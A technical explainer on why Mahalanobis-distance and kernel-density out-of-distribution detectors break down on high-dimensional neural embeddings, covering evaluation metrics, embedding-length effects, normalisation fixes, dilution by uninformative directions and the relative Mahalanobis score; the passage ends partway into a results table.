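# Why Mahalanobis-distance and kernel-density detectors fail on high-dimensional learned embeddings

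## How the two detectors work and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs to a machine-learning system that do not resemble the data used to build it. Inputs from the same source as that data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of categories, even when none of them fits. A classifier of skin lesions will assign a diagnosis to a photograph of a carpet, possibly with high confidence. A detector gives each input an outlier score, and the operator rejects inputs that score above some threshold or refers them to a person.

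Two of the simplest detectors fit a probability density to the known data and treat improbable inputs as unfamiliar. The first fits a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance. The second uses a kernel density estimate (KDE), which makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. Both usually work on an input's embedding, which is a neural network's internal description of it.

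### Embeddings, and why one fits a density to them

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and training adjusts the arithmetic until the last list points to the right category for most of the training examples. The embedding is usually the second-to-last list, a vector of d numbers. In *Seeing Abnormal from Normal* (2026), a study of kidney tissue, d is 256, and in many image networks it is one or two thousand. Each input is then a point in a space with d axes, where training has pulled inputs of the same category together.

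Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two images show the same kind of thing. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog whose fur matches a cat's in texture and colour. Pixel by pixel, the dog can be closer to that cat than cats of different breeds are to each other. Distance becomes meaningful only once a network has extracted features such as whiskers and slit pupils.

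The detectors model the known data, which are plentiful, and flag inputs that depart from the model. Training a second classifier to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones would require labelled examples of both, but Ruff and colleagues explain that examples of the unfamiliar are scarce and never cover everything that could turn up.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. A density fitted to ID data supplies only the second of these. For example, of two equally large regions of the embedding space, the left might hold 1% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs, and the right 0.1% of ID inputs and 0.01% of OOD inputs. Ranking by ID density alone makes the right region look more anomalous, because its ID density is ten times lower. But the ratio is 10 on the left and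 0.1 on the right, so a detector should flag the left region. The two rankings agree if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, and Ruff and colleagues note that kernel density detectors tacitly assume this. ID data alone can't test this assumption.

### The Mahalanobis score

Suppose the known data consist of n examples with embeddings $z_i$ and class labels $y_i$, and that class c has $n_c$ of them. The fit begins with the mean embedding of each class:

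$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

Next comes a single covariance matrix, which pools every example's deviation from its own class mean:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

This is a table of d by d numbers. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates within classes, and the remaining entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. All classes share the one table, hence the name tied covariance. The Mahalanobis score of a new embedding z is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that covariance:

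$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

A high score means an unfamiliar input, though many papers negate this score and call it a confidence. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant that depends only on Σ and d. Since the classes share Σ, they share the constant, so the nearest class in this distance is also the class that gives z the highest density.

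A second way of writing the score makes its behaviour much easier to see. Any covariance matrix has d perpendicular axes, its eigen-directions $v_1,\dots,v_d$, with a variance $\lambda_k$ along each. Let $a_k = v_k^{\top}(z-\mu_c)$ be the coordinate of the deviation along axis k. Then, in the form that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) use in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, the squared distance to class c is

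$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Each term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared deviation along one eigen-direction, divided by the expected variance in that direction. This division whitens the data, meaning it rescales every eigen-direction to unit variance, so all d directions are weighted equally. Averaged over the examples used to fit the covariance, with each example measured from its own class mean, every term equals exactly one regardless of its eigenvalue.

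A two-dimensional case shows how far this can depart from ordinary distance. Let one class have its mean at the origin and let the covariance be

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the data form a long cloud along the diagonal. The variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along the direction (1, −1). We can compare the points A = (3, 3) and B = (2, −2).

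- The squared Euclidean distance of A from the mean is 9 + 9 = 18. All of it lies along the long axis, so the Mahalanobis score is 18/9 = 2.
- The squared Euclidean distance of B is 4 + 4 = 8. All of it lies along the short axis, so the Mahalanobis score is 8/1 = 8.

A is the outlier by Euclidean distance, but B is the outlier by Mahalanobis distance. If the class is Gaussian, B is the right answer, because about 37% of the class's members have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as A's, and fewer than 2% have one at least as large as B's.

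Adding a second class with its mean at (3, −3) lowers B's score from 8 to 2, because B differs from that mean by (−1, 1), a squared distance of 2 along the short axis. A is at a squared distance of 20 from the new class, so it keeps its score of 2. Because the score is the minimum over classes, an input needs to resemble only one known class to pass.

### The kernel density score

A kernel density estimate keeps every stored example and places a small bump on it. The density at z is the average height of all the bumps there. With Gaussian bumps of width h, the outlier score is

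$$S(z) = -\log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)\right]$$

The formula omits a normalising factor that is the same for every z and so doesn't affect the ranking. It uses Euclidean distance. Some versions fit one density to all the examples, while others fit one to each class. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, an audit of detectors on skin-lesion images, Tran (2026) fits a separate density to each of eight classes and scores an input by the highest of the eight.

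The width h, called the bandwidth, sets how far a stored example's influence reaches. We can see its effect by placing stored examples at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and computing the average bump height at three places.

| Bandwidth | At 1, on a stored example | At 1.5, between two | At 4, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.0000025 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

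At a bandwidth of 1, the estimate works as intended. At 0.1, the density drops sharply between the examples, so an ordinary point at 1.5 is rated more than 100,000 times less probable than its neighbour at 1. At 10, the kernels overlap so much that even the outside point looks normal. Choosing a bandwidth is harder in hundreds of dimensions, where a good one may not exist.

### AUROC and FPR95

Both detectors rank inputs by outlier score, so they are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A random detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1 (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

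Suppose a detector gives twenty ID inputs the scores 1 through 20, and five OOD inputs the scores 12.5, 17.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. There are 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD input at 12.5 scores higher than twelve ID inputs, and the other four score higher than 17, 18, 20 and 20. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 87 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.87.

An operator, however, has to pick a threshold, normally using only ID data. A common choice is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold. Here the threshold is just above 19, which accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs and three of the five OOD inputs. FPR95 is therefore 60%, which is poor even though the AUROC is respectable.

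Published false-positive rates need care because papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) takes ID as positive, which gives the definition above. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) did the same, but its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), takes OOD as positive. It reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the toy example, catching at least 95% of the five OOD inputs means catching all five, which also flags the eight ID inputs from 13 to 20. The false-positive rate is then 40% instead of 60%, for the same detector on the same data. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

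If the five OOD inputs instead score 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 10.5, they win 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.3, and all five pass the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than a coin flip, though the scores may still have some structure. For example, the AUROC would also be 0.5 if half of the OOD inputs scored below every ID input and half scored above. An AUROC of 0.3 is worse than chance, since the OOD input looks more typical than the ID input in 70% of pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.3 into 0.7, but an operator without labelled OOD examples cannot know that the sign needs reversing, and the original sign may be right for other OOD data.

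### Near-OOD, far-OOD and collapse

The difficulty of the task depends on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the known data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, while far-OOD inputs are very different. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplane and bird. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues divide the unfamiliar images by content, counting photographs of other objects as near-OOD and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand categories leave no clear line between near and far, so for ImageNet they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors do worse on the near-OOD group there because of how the groups were chosen, so the gap is not a new finding.

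Definitions also differ on whether a change of appearance alone makes an input OOD. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. If OOD is defined by source, images from a hospital's new camera are OOD, and the hospital may well want the detector to flag the change.

A detector collapses when its AUROC falls to near or below 0.5 on data that it should have flagged. Rashidi uses the word in this sense in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to normal footage from one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.704 on test footage from the same dataset and 0.497 on footage from others. Tran measured an AUROC clearly below chance, about 0.40, for skin images from a second source.

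### Where the two scores came from

P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936, and kernel density estimates are also decades older than deep learning, but applying either to the features of deep networks is recent. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) applied a Gaussian kernel density to the last hidden layer, comparing each input only with training examples of the class the network predicted for it. (The paper's kernel divides by σ² where the formula above has 2h², so its σ is √2 times h.) Combining the density with the network's uncertainty about its output gave an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits.

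A year later, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the Mahalanobis score with class means and tied covariance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They justified this by noting that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term quadratic in z is the same for all classes and cancels when the classes are compared. This leaves a linear function of z for each class, which is also the form of a standard network's last layer. From this they inferred that trained features "might also follow" such a Gaussian model. But a linear classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, since many other distributions lead to linear classifiers too, and real features often violate the model.

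Even so, the early results were strong. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45.5% for the plain score, against an AUROC of 0.899 for the older method of using the classifier's top probability. They then moved each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring and combined scores from several layers, which raised the AUROC to 0.991 and cut FPR95 to 3.6%. But they tuned the settings for that version on 1,000 images from the same OOD source as the test. Tuning on artificially perturbed ID images instead gave an AUROC of 0.955 and an FPR95 of 24.2%. House numbers are also far-OOD for CIFAR-10, which makes them easier to detect. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) still place the method among the most effective on ImageNet, but find that its performance varies widely from one network to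 the next.

Feinman and colleagues built their detector to catch adversarial samples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Lee and colleagues also tested theirs on such samples. Deliberate evasion is a separate problem, because an attacker can study the detector and adapt. The failures discussed here occur without an attacker. They come from natural shifts, such as a new camera, clinic or category of object, and from evaluations that overstate or understate how well a detector works.

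## What the Gaussian model assumes and how real features depart from it

The Mahalanobis score measures improbability correctly only if the density behind it is right. That density rests on two assumptions:

- The embeddings of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution around the class mean $\mu_c$.
- All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, so they differ only in where their means lie.

Lee and colleagues offered some experimental support for this model, but their results show only that the classes are far apart. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the network's own output layer, and a two-dimensional map of CIFAR-10 embeddings showed ten separate clusters. Compact clusters of almost any shape would pass both tests. Outlier detection depends on the shape, because the score depends on an estimate of how far a class normally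 extends from its mean in each direction.

A standard classifier scores each class by the inner product of the embedding with a weight vector for that class, so its prediction depends largely on the angle between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, point out that the classes should therefore spread out from the origin like the spokes of a wheel. They found this pattern when they trained a network with a two-dimensional embedding on handwritten digits. Each class was elongated in its own direction, so no single covariance matrix could describe all ten.

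### Why the lengths should barely vary

The Gaussian model makes a prediction about high-dimensional embeddings that is easy to check. Within a class, the length of the vector, also called its norm, should be almost constant. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along eigen-direction k and $m_k$ the coordinate of the class mean along it. Under the model, the squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ has mean and variance

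$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(\lambda_k+m_k^2),\qquad V=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(2\lambda_k^2+4\lambda_k m_k^2)$$

Müller and Hein combine these with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its mean:

$$P\left(\left|\lVert z\rVert^2-E\right|\ge\epsilon\right)\le\frac{V}{\epsilon^2}$$

Under the Gaussian model, the squared length is a sum of d independent contributions, one from each eigen-direction. Some are larger than average and others smaller, so most of the deviations cancel. If every direction has zero mean and unit variance, the squared length averages d, with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2d}$. In two dimensions the squared length is 2 ± 2, so lengths vary a lot. In 1,024 dimensions it is 1,024 ± 45, and the length itself is about 32 ± 0.7. Nearly all the points then lie in a thin shell, even though the density is highest at the centre.

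Uneven variances weaken this effect, because a few large contributions cancel less well than many small ones. In a 512-dimensional network that Kamoi and Kobayashi examined, nine directions held about 70% of the variance. If those nine have equal variances and the other 503 share the rest equally, the squared distance from the class mean has a standard deviation of 33% of its average, compared with 6% if all 512 variances were equal. A fair test therefore has to compare real lengths with those the fitted Gaussian would produce, using its actual means and covariance.

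### What the measurements show

Müller and Hein tested the Gaussian model on SwinV2-B, an image network that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. They fitted the class means and tied covariance, drew artificial embeddings from the resulting Gaussians, and compared their lengths with those of the real training embeddings. The simulated lengths barely varied within a class. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian produces.

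They also drew quantile plots, which sort the observed values along one direction and plot them against the values expected from a Gaussian, so Gaussian data fall on a straight line. For SwinV2-B and another network, DeiT3-B, the plots bent away from the line at the ends, again indicating heavy tails. These plots pool the deviations of all classes, so they cannot show which assumption has failed. Even if every class is Gaussian, when half of the classes have a variance of 0.5 and half a variance of 1.5, the pooled variance is 1 but deviations beyond 4 occur more than eight times as often as in a single Gaussian with that variance.

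To test the shared covariance separately, Müller and Hein computed a variance-deviation score. They first whiten the embeddings, so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. Then they take one class's variance along a random direction, subtract 1, square the result, and average over all directions and classes. With $\Sigma_c$ as the covariance of class c, the average for that class is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A)^2}{d(d+2)},\qquad A=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

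A model would score 0.25 if every class's variance were 50% above or below the shared value in all directions. SwinV2-B scores 0.26 and DeiT3-B scores 0.24. A vision transformer (ViT) trained with augreg, a tuned mix of image augmentation and regularisation, scores 0.05. Sampling noise can't explain these values, because with more than a thousand images per class it would add only about 0.002 for Gaussian data.

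ViT-augreg also comes close to the Gaussian prediction on the other tests. Its feature vectors vary little in length, and its quantile plots are nearly straight. Müller and Hein compared detection with the two models on NINCO, a set of photographs screened to exclude anything in an ImageNet category. The Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-augreg, although ViT-augreg is the less accurate classifier, at 84.5%.

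The good fit comes from how ViT-augreg was trained, not from its architecture. Another network, augreg2, has the same architecture and starts from the same pretrained weights, but its final training stage used a different learning rate and different augmentations, which most users would regard as a detail. It classifies slightly better than ViT-augreg, at 85.1%, but the lengths of its feature vectors vary widely and its variance-deviation score is 0.14. It also misses more than twice as many outliers on NINCO, with an FPR95 of 69.8%.

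### How length leaks into the score

Müller and Hein plotted the score of each test image against the length of its embedding. For SwinV2-B and most other networks, long embeddings got high outlier scores and short ones got low scores, whether the image was ID or OOD. We can see why by writing an embedding as a length r times a direction e, where e has length one. Its squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is then

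$$r^2\,e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e\;-\;2r\,e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\;+\;\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term grows with the square of the embedding's length. The middle term lowers the distance if the embedding points the same way as the class mean. The last term is the squared distance from the origin to the class mean. When an OOD input's embedding doesn't point towards any class mean, the middle term is small, so the distance depends mostly on the embedding's length.

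For example, if d is 1,024, training examples have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their own class means. Suppose an OOD input has a first term of 900, a middle term of zero, and a last term of 500 for the nearest class. Its score is 1,400, so it looks unusual. Halving the input's length without changing its direction reduces the first term to 225 and the score to 725, which makes it look more typical than the average training example. At length zero, the score is 500. The origin can score this low because a Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, even though nearly all of its points lie in a shell further out.

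Pooling variance across classes distorts the scores when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and an equally large class has a standard deviation of 3 because its embeddings are longer. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. That direction adds 9/5 = 1.8 to the score of an ordinary member of the wide class, one standard deviation from its mean. It adds the same amount for an input three standard deviations from the mean of the narrow class, although that input should look suspicious. Images from wide classes also receive many of the highest in-distribution scores, which raises the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The detector then accepts unfamiliar inputs with short embeddings, because their scores fall below the threshold.

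Müller and Hein tested the role of length by rescaling the SwinV2-B embeddings of the NINCO images while leaving the ImageNet embeddings unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the lengths, but accepted every one when they halved the lengths or multiplied the embeddings by zero, which puts every OOD image at the origin. Doubling and halving don't change an embedding's direction, so the difference between those two results came from length alone.

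This also explains why detectors based on Mahalanobis distance often accept black or other single-colour images, which look nothing like photographs. Such images contain little for the network to respond to, so its activations are weak and the embedding is short. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests on simple synthetic images, including noise patterns, and counted a test as failed if the FPR95 was at least 10%. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, a method that matches images to captions.

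Unlike these synthetic images, NINCO's photographs tend to have longer embeddings than ImageNet images in many networks, which raises their scores. But many NINCO images still have short embeddings, and the score does not detect those.

### Dividing each embedding by its length

Müller and Hein propose a fix, Mahalanobis++, which replaces every embedding z with $z/\lVert z\rVert$. This must be done before fitting, so that the class means and covariance describe the normalised embeddings, and again for each new input. All the points then lie on a sphere of radius one, and two inputs whose embeddings have the same direction get the same score. The Gaussian model implies that lengths within a class are nearly constant, so normalising matters most where they vary more than the model implies.

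Normalising brings the quantile plots closer to a straight line in networks whose features have heavy tails. It also makes the class variances more alike, as the table shows for seven of the networks that Müller and Hein measured. All seven had extra pretraining on larger image collections. In the table, "Raw" means without normalisation.

| Network | Variance deviation, raw | Variance deviation, normalised | FPR95 on NINCO, raw | FPR95 on NINCO, normalised |
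|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. Normalising the embeddings lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and raised the average AUROC from 0.891 to 0.912. On NINCO alone, the average FPR95 fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. After normalising, SwinV2-B and the CLIP network also passed all 17 tests on synthetic images, but ConvNeXt-B without extra pretraining still failed 15 of them, down from 16, so short embeddings can't fully explain its failures.

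Normalising the embeddings to unit length helped most on a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where it raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on NINCO from 0.482, about chance, to 0.881. This loss pulls images of the same class together by comparing only the directions of their embeddings, so it does not control their lengths. For two networks trained with the same loss on CIFAR-10, normalising raised the AUROC from 0.590 and 0.642 to 0.968 each. The Mahalanobis score can therefore fall to chance because of the lengths alone, even when the directions still contain all the information needed for detection.

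Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, repeated the comparison and also found large gains. Over three ImageNet networks, normalisation raised the average AUROC from 0.802 to 0.878 and lowered FPR95 from 62.9% to 47.4%. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred categories, it raised the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.828. Müller and Hein had tested a different ResNet-18 on the same six OOD datasets and got 0.785 before normalisation and 0.817 after. The two networks differ by more than 0.11 with the plain score but only about 0.01 with the normalised one, so most of the difference between these two networks came from the feature lengths.

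Normalising helps less when a network's feature lengths are already well behaved. Detection got worse for three of the 44 networks, on average over the five datasets. Two are augreg transformers, whose FPR95 rose by two or three points. The third is a standard ResNet-50, whose FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports an average improvement of only 1.2 points in FPR95 over twelve transformers, and makes the strength of the normalisation adjustable.

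Normalising discards an embedding's length, which can itself be a sign of familiarity. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that the usual training loss pushes embeddings of training images to be long, so unseen images often have shorter ones. According to *T2FNorm* (2023), a positive activation in many networks marks the presence of a learned feature, so an image with few of those features gets a short embedding. *DAVIS* (2026) also describes weaker and more uniform activations for OOD images.

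The plain Mahalanobis score gives short embeddings low outlier scores, which is backwards if unfamiliar inputs have short embeddings. In that case, normalising the embeddings removes a misleading influence. Anyone who wants to use length as evidence has to add it as a separate term with the right sign, which isn't always known. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often have longer embeddings than ID images, contrary to the usual rule that they have shorter ones. They suggest that the rule may hold only for networks with special training.

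### Does the density have to be right?

These misfits may not matter, because a density can be badly wrong and still rank inputs well, as long as OOD inputs land where it is low. Kamoi and Kobayashi give good evidence for this. They replaced the class-by-class model with a single Gaussian fitted to all the embeddings, ignoring the classes. The single Gaussian describes ten separate clusters much less accurately, yet on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set, it had the same AUROC as the original score, 0.939.

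They then computed the original score without the nine directions of largest variance, and the AUROC was 0.941. With only those nine directions, it was 0.881. So the score depended mostly on directions in which the data vary little, and describing the main clusters poorly did little harm. The two models don't always perform equally, however. In tests of a different network on OOD data not used for tuning, the single Gaussian's AUROC was about 4 to 5 points lower than the original score's on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 3 points higher on CIFAR-100.

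Müller and Hein's results also support the objection. ConvNeXtV2-B violates the shared-covariance assumption much more than ViT-augreg does, with a variance deviation of 0.23 against 0.05, but its FPR95 on NINCO is slightly lower. Across the eleven networks for which Müller and Hein report both measures, the rank correlation is only 0.07. So one can't use variance deviation to predict how well the plain score will work on a network.

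A poor Gaussian fit harms detection when it is tied to a property that can differ between ID and OOD inputs, most clearly embedding length. In the rescaling experiment, length could change the result from perfect detection to total failure. Normalising improved detection in 41 of 44 networks, so removing the influence of length usually helps. These gains don't show that the embeddings must become Gaussian, because normalising both improves the fit and removes the influence of length.

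Kim and Yoon's results suggest that the covariance sometimes adds little once feature vectors have equal length. Across their three ImageNet networks, the average AUROC was 0.874 for Euclidean distance and 0.878 for Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein found a bigger difference in FPR95 between the normalised Mahalanobis score and cosine similarity, which also ignores length but does not use the covariance. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, the FPR95 was 31.3% with the normalised Mahalanobis score and 45.9% with cosine similarity.

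How much a wrong density matters also depends on the metric. Without normalisation, SwinV2-B has an AUROC of 0.894 on NINCO, only 0.047 below ViT-augreg, but its FPR95 is 27 points worse. Heavy tails raise the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still accept more than half of the unfamiliar images.

The density has to be right if the threshold comes from theory. If a class is Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distances of its members from the class mean follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on detecting unusual observations, bases a statistical test on this. With 1,024 dimensions, 5% of known inputs should score above about 1,100. Real embeddings with heavy tails or unequal class variances can exceed that value much more often,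 causing more false alarms than planned. Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out ID data avoids this error but does not improve how the detector ranks inputs.

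## How uninformative directions drown the signal

A Mahalanobis detector can fail even when its Gaussian model is correct and we know the class means and covariance exactly. The score is a sum of d equally weighted terms, one per eigen-direction, so if an unfamiliar input differs from the known data in only a few directions, random variation in the others can hide the difference.

### The dilution formula

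After whitening, an ID input's deviation from its class mean has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the sum of their squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so ID scores have mean d and variance 2d.

Now suppose that OOD inputs have the same spread, but their centre lies a whitened distance r from the nearest class mean. Whitening makes all directions alike, so we can put the whole shift on the first coordinate, x. Its square becomes

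$$(x+r)^2 = x^2+2rx+r^2$$

which has mean 1 + r² and variance 2 + 4r². OOD scores therefore have mean d + r² and variance 2d + 4r². The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean r² and variance 4d + 4r², and with many directions it is roughly normal. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{4d+4r^2}}\right)$$

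where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. (This ignores the minimum over classes, which matters little when the classes are far apart.)

A shift of eight standard deviations (r = 8) would be obvious in a plot of that one direction. With d = 50, the fraction is 64/√456 = 3.00 and the AUROC is about 0.999. With d = 2,000, the fraction drops to 64/√8,256 = 0.70, the AUROC falls to about 0.76, and FPR95 rises from under 1% to about 74%. The table gives the approximate AUROC for smaller and larger shifts.

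| Whitened shift r | d = 50 | d = 512 | d = 1,024 | d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 12 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Extra directions harm detection when they add variance to the score without adding to the shift. A high dimension does no harm if the extra directions carry some of the signal. For example, if each direction contributes a shift of only a quarter of a standard deviation, so that r² = d/16, the AUROC rises from 0.58 with 50 directions to 0.91 with 2,000.

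The formula gives an AUROC above 0.5 for any r above zero, so dilution can bring a detector close to chance but can't reverse its ranking. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 needs another cause, such as OOD inputs that vary less than ID inputs.

### The 120 directions

Ren and colleagues identified this problem in 2021. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. They sorted the eigen-directions from largest variance to smallest and averaged each direction's term in the score separately over ID and OOD test images. The OOD averages were clearly higher in the first 120 directions but about the same as the ID averages in the rest, which made up a large part of the total score. The total score had an AUROC of 0.750.

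If the later directions only add noise, leaving them out should help. When Ren and colleagues computed the score from the top directions alone, the AUROC rose to 0.797 with 76 directions and fell as they added more. They chose 76 by trying every cut-off on the OOD data, which an operator can't do.

They also reproduced the effect in a simulation with only one informative direction out of 1,024. Two known classes had means of −1 and +1 along that direction, the OOD inputs were centred at −3 and +3, and the standard deviation was 0.25 everywhere, so each OOD group was eight standard deviations from the nearest class. The informative direction alone separated ID from OOD inputs, but the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.8313. The dilution formula gives 0.834 for r = 8 and d = 1,024. The simulation used 10,000 training examples per class, so poor estimates of the means and covariance can't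 be the main reason for the failure.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The remedy that Ren and colleagues proposed is to subtract a second distance that contains the same noise. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings, ignoring the class labels, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. With $M_c(z)$ as the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and $M_0(z)$ as the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is

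$$R(z)=\min_c\,[M_c(z)-M_0(z)]$$

When all class means coincide along an eigen-direction, the within-class variance there equals the total variance, and the deviation from the class mean equals the deviation from the overall mean. The direction therefore contributes equally to both distances and cancels in their difference, apart from sampling error in the two covariances.

A direction that separates the classes doesn't cancel when the background distance is subtracted from the class distance. In the simulation, the within-class variance along the informative direction is 0.0625 and the total variance is 1.0625. For OOD inputs centred at 3, that direction adds an average of 65 to the class distance and 8.5 to the background distance, a difference of about 56. For ID inputs, it adds an average of 1 to each, so the difference averages zero. The relative score separated the two groups with an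 AUROC of 1.

Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that a class-free Gaussian of this kind worked as well as the original score when the OOD images were house numbers. But on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.529 for the background distance alone, close to chance. Subtracting it from the original score therefore removes noise but little signal, and it raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

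The relative score is also a likelihood ratio. If $p_c$ is the Gaussian density of class c and $p_0$ the background density, then

$$R(z)=-2\max_c\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)}+\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every input. The ideal score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, so the relative score in effect uses $p_0$ as a guess at the OOD density. The assumption is that unfamiliar inputs fall in the same broad region as the known data but don't belong to any known class.

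Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, make this reading precise. They model the data as a mixture of Gaussian classes in which a new input always has some chance of starting a new class. They prove that the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class nearly equal a rescaled relative score when the class means are drawn from one broad Gaussian, the classes are narrow compared with the whole dataset, and each class has many examples. Even then, the log-odds and the rescaled score can differ by up to the logarithm of the number of classes. The relative score therefore suits new categories of the same kind as the known ones.

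However, cancellation can also remove evidence that an input is OOD. A new camera, for example, might shift inputs along a direction that doesn't separate the known classes. Such a shift raises both distances equally, so it disappears from the relative score, while the plain score retains it in diluted form.

### Results with the relative score

Ren and colleagues' worst results came from a genomics task. The known data were DNA sequences of 250 base pairs from ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD data came from 60 other classes. The table gives the AUROC of both scores on this task and three others. CLINC consists of user requests to a digital assistant, and its OOD data are requests outside the supported categories. BERT, a language network, was pretrained on DNA for the genomics task and on ordinary text for CLINC.

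| ID data, then OOD data | Network | Plain score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
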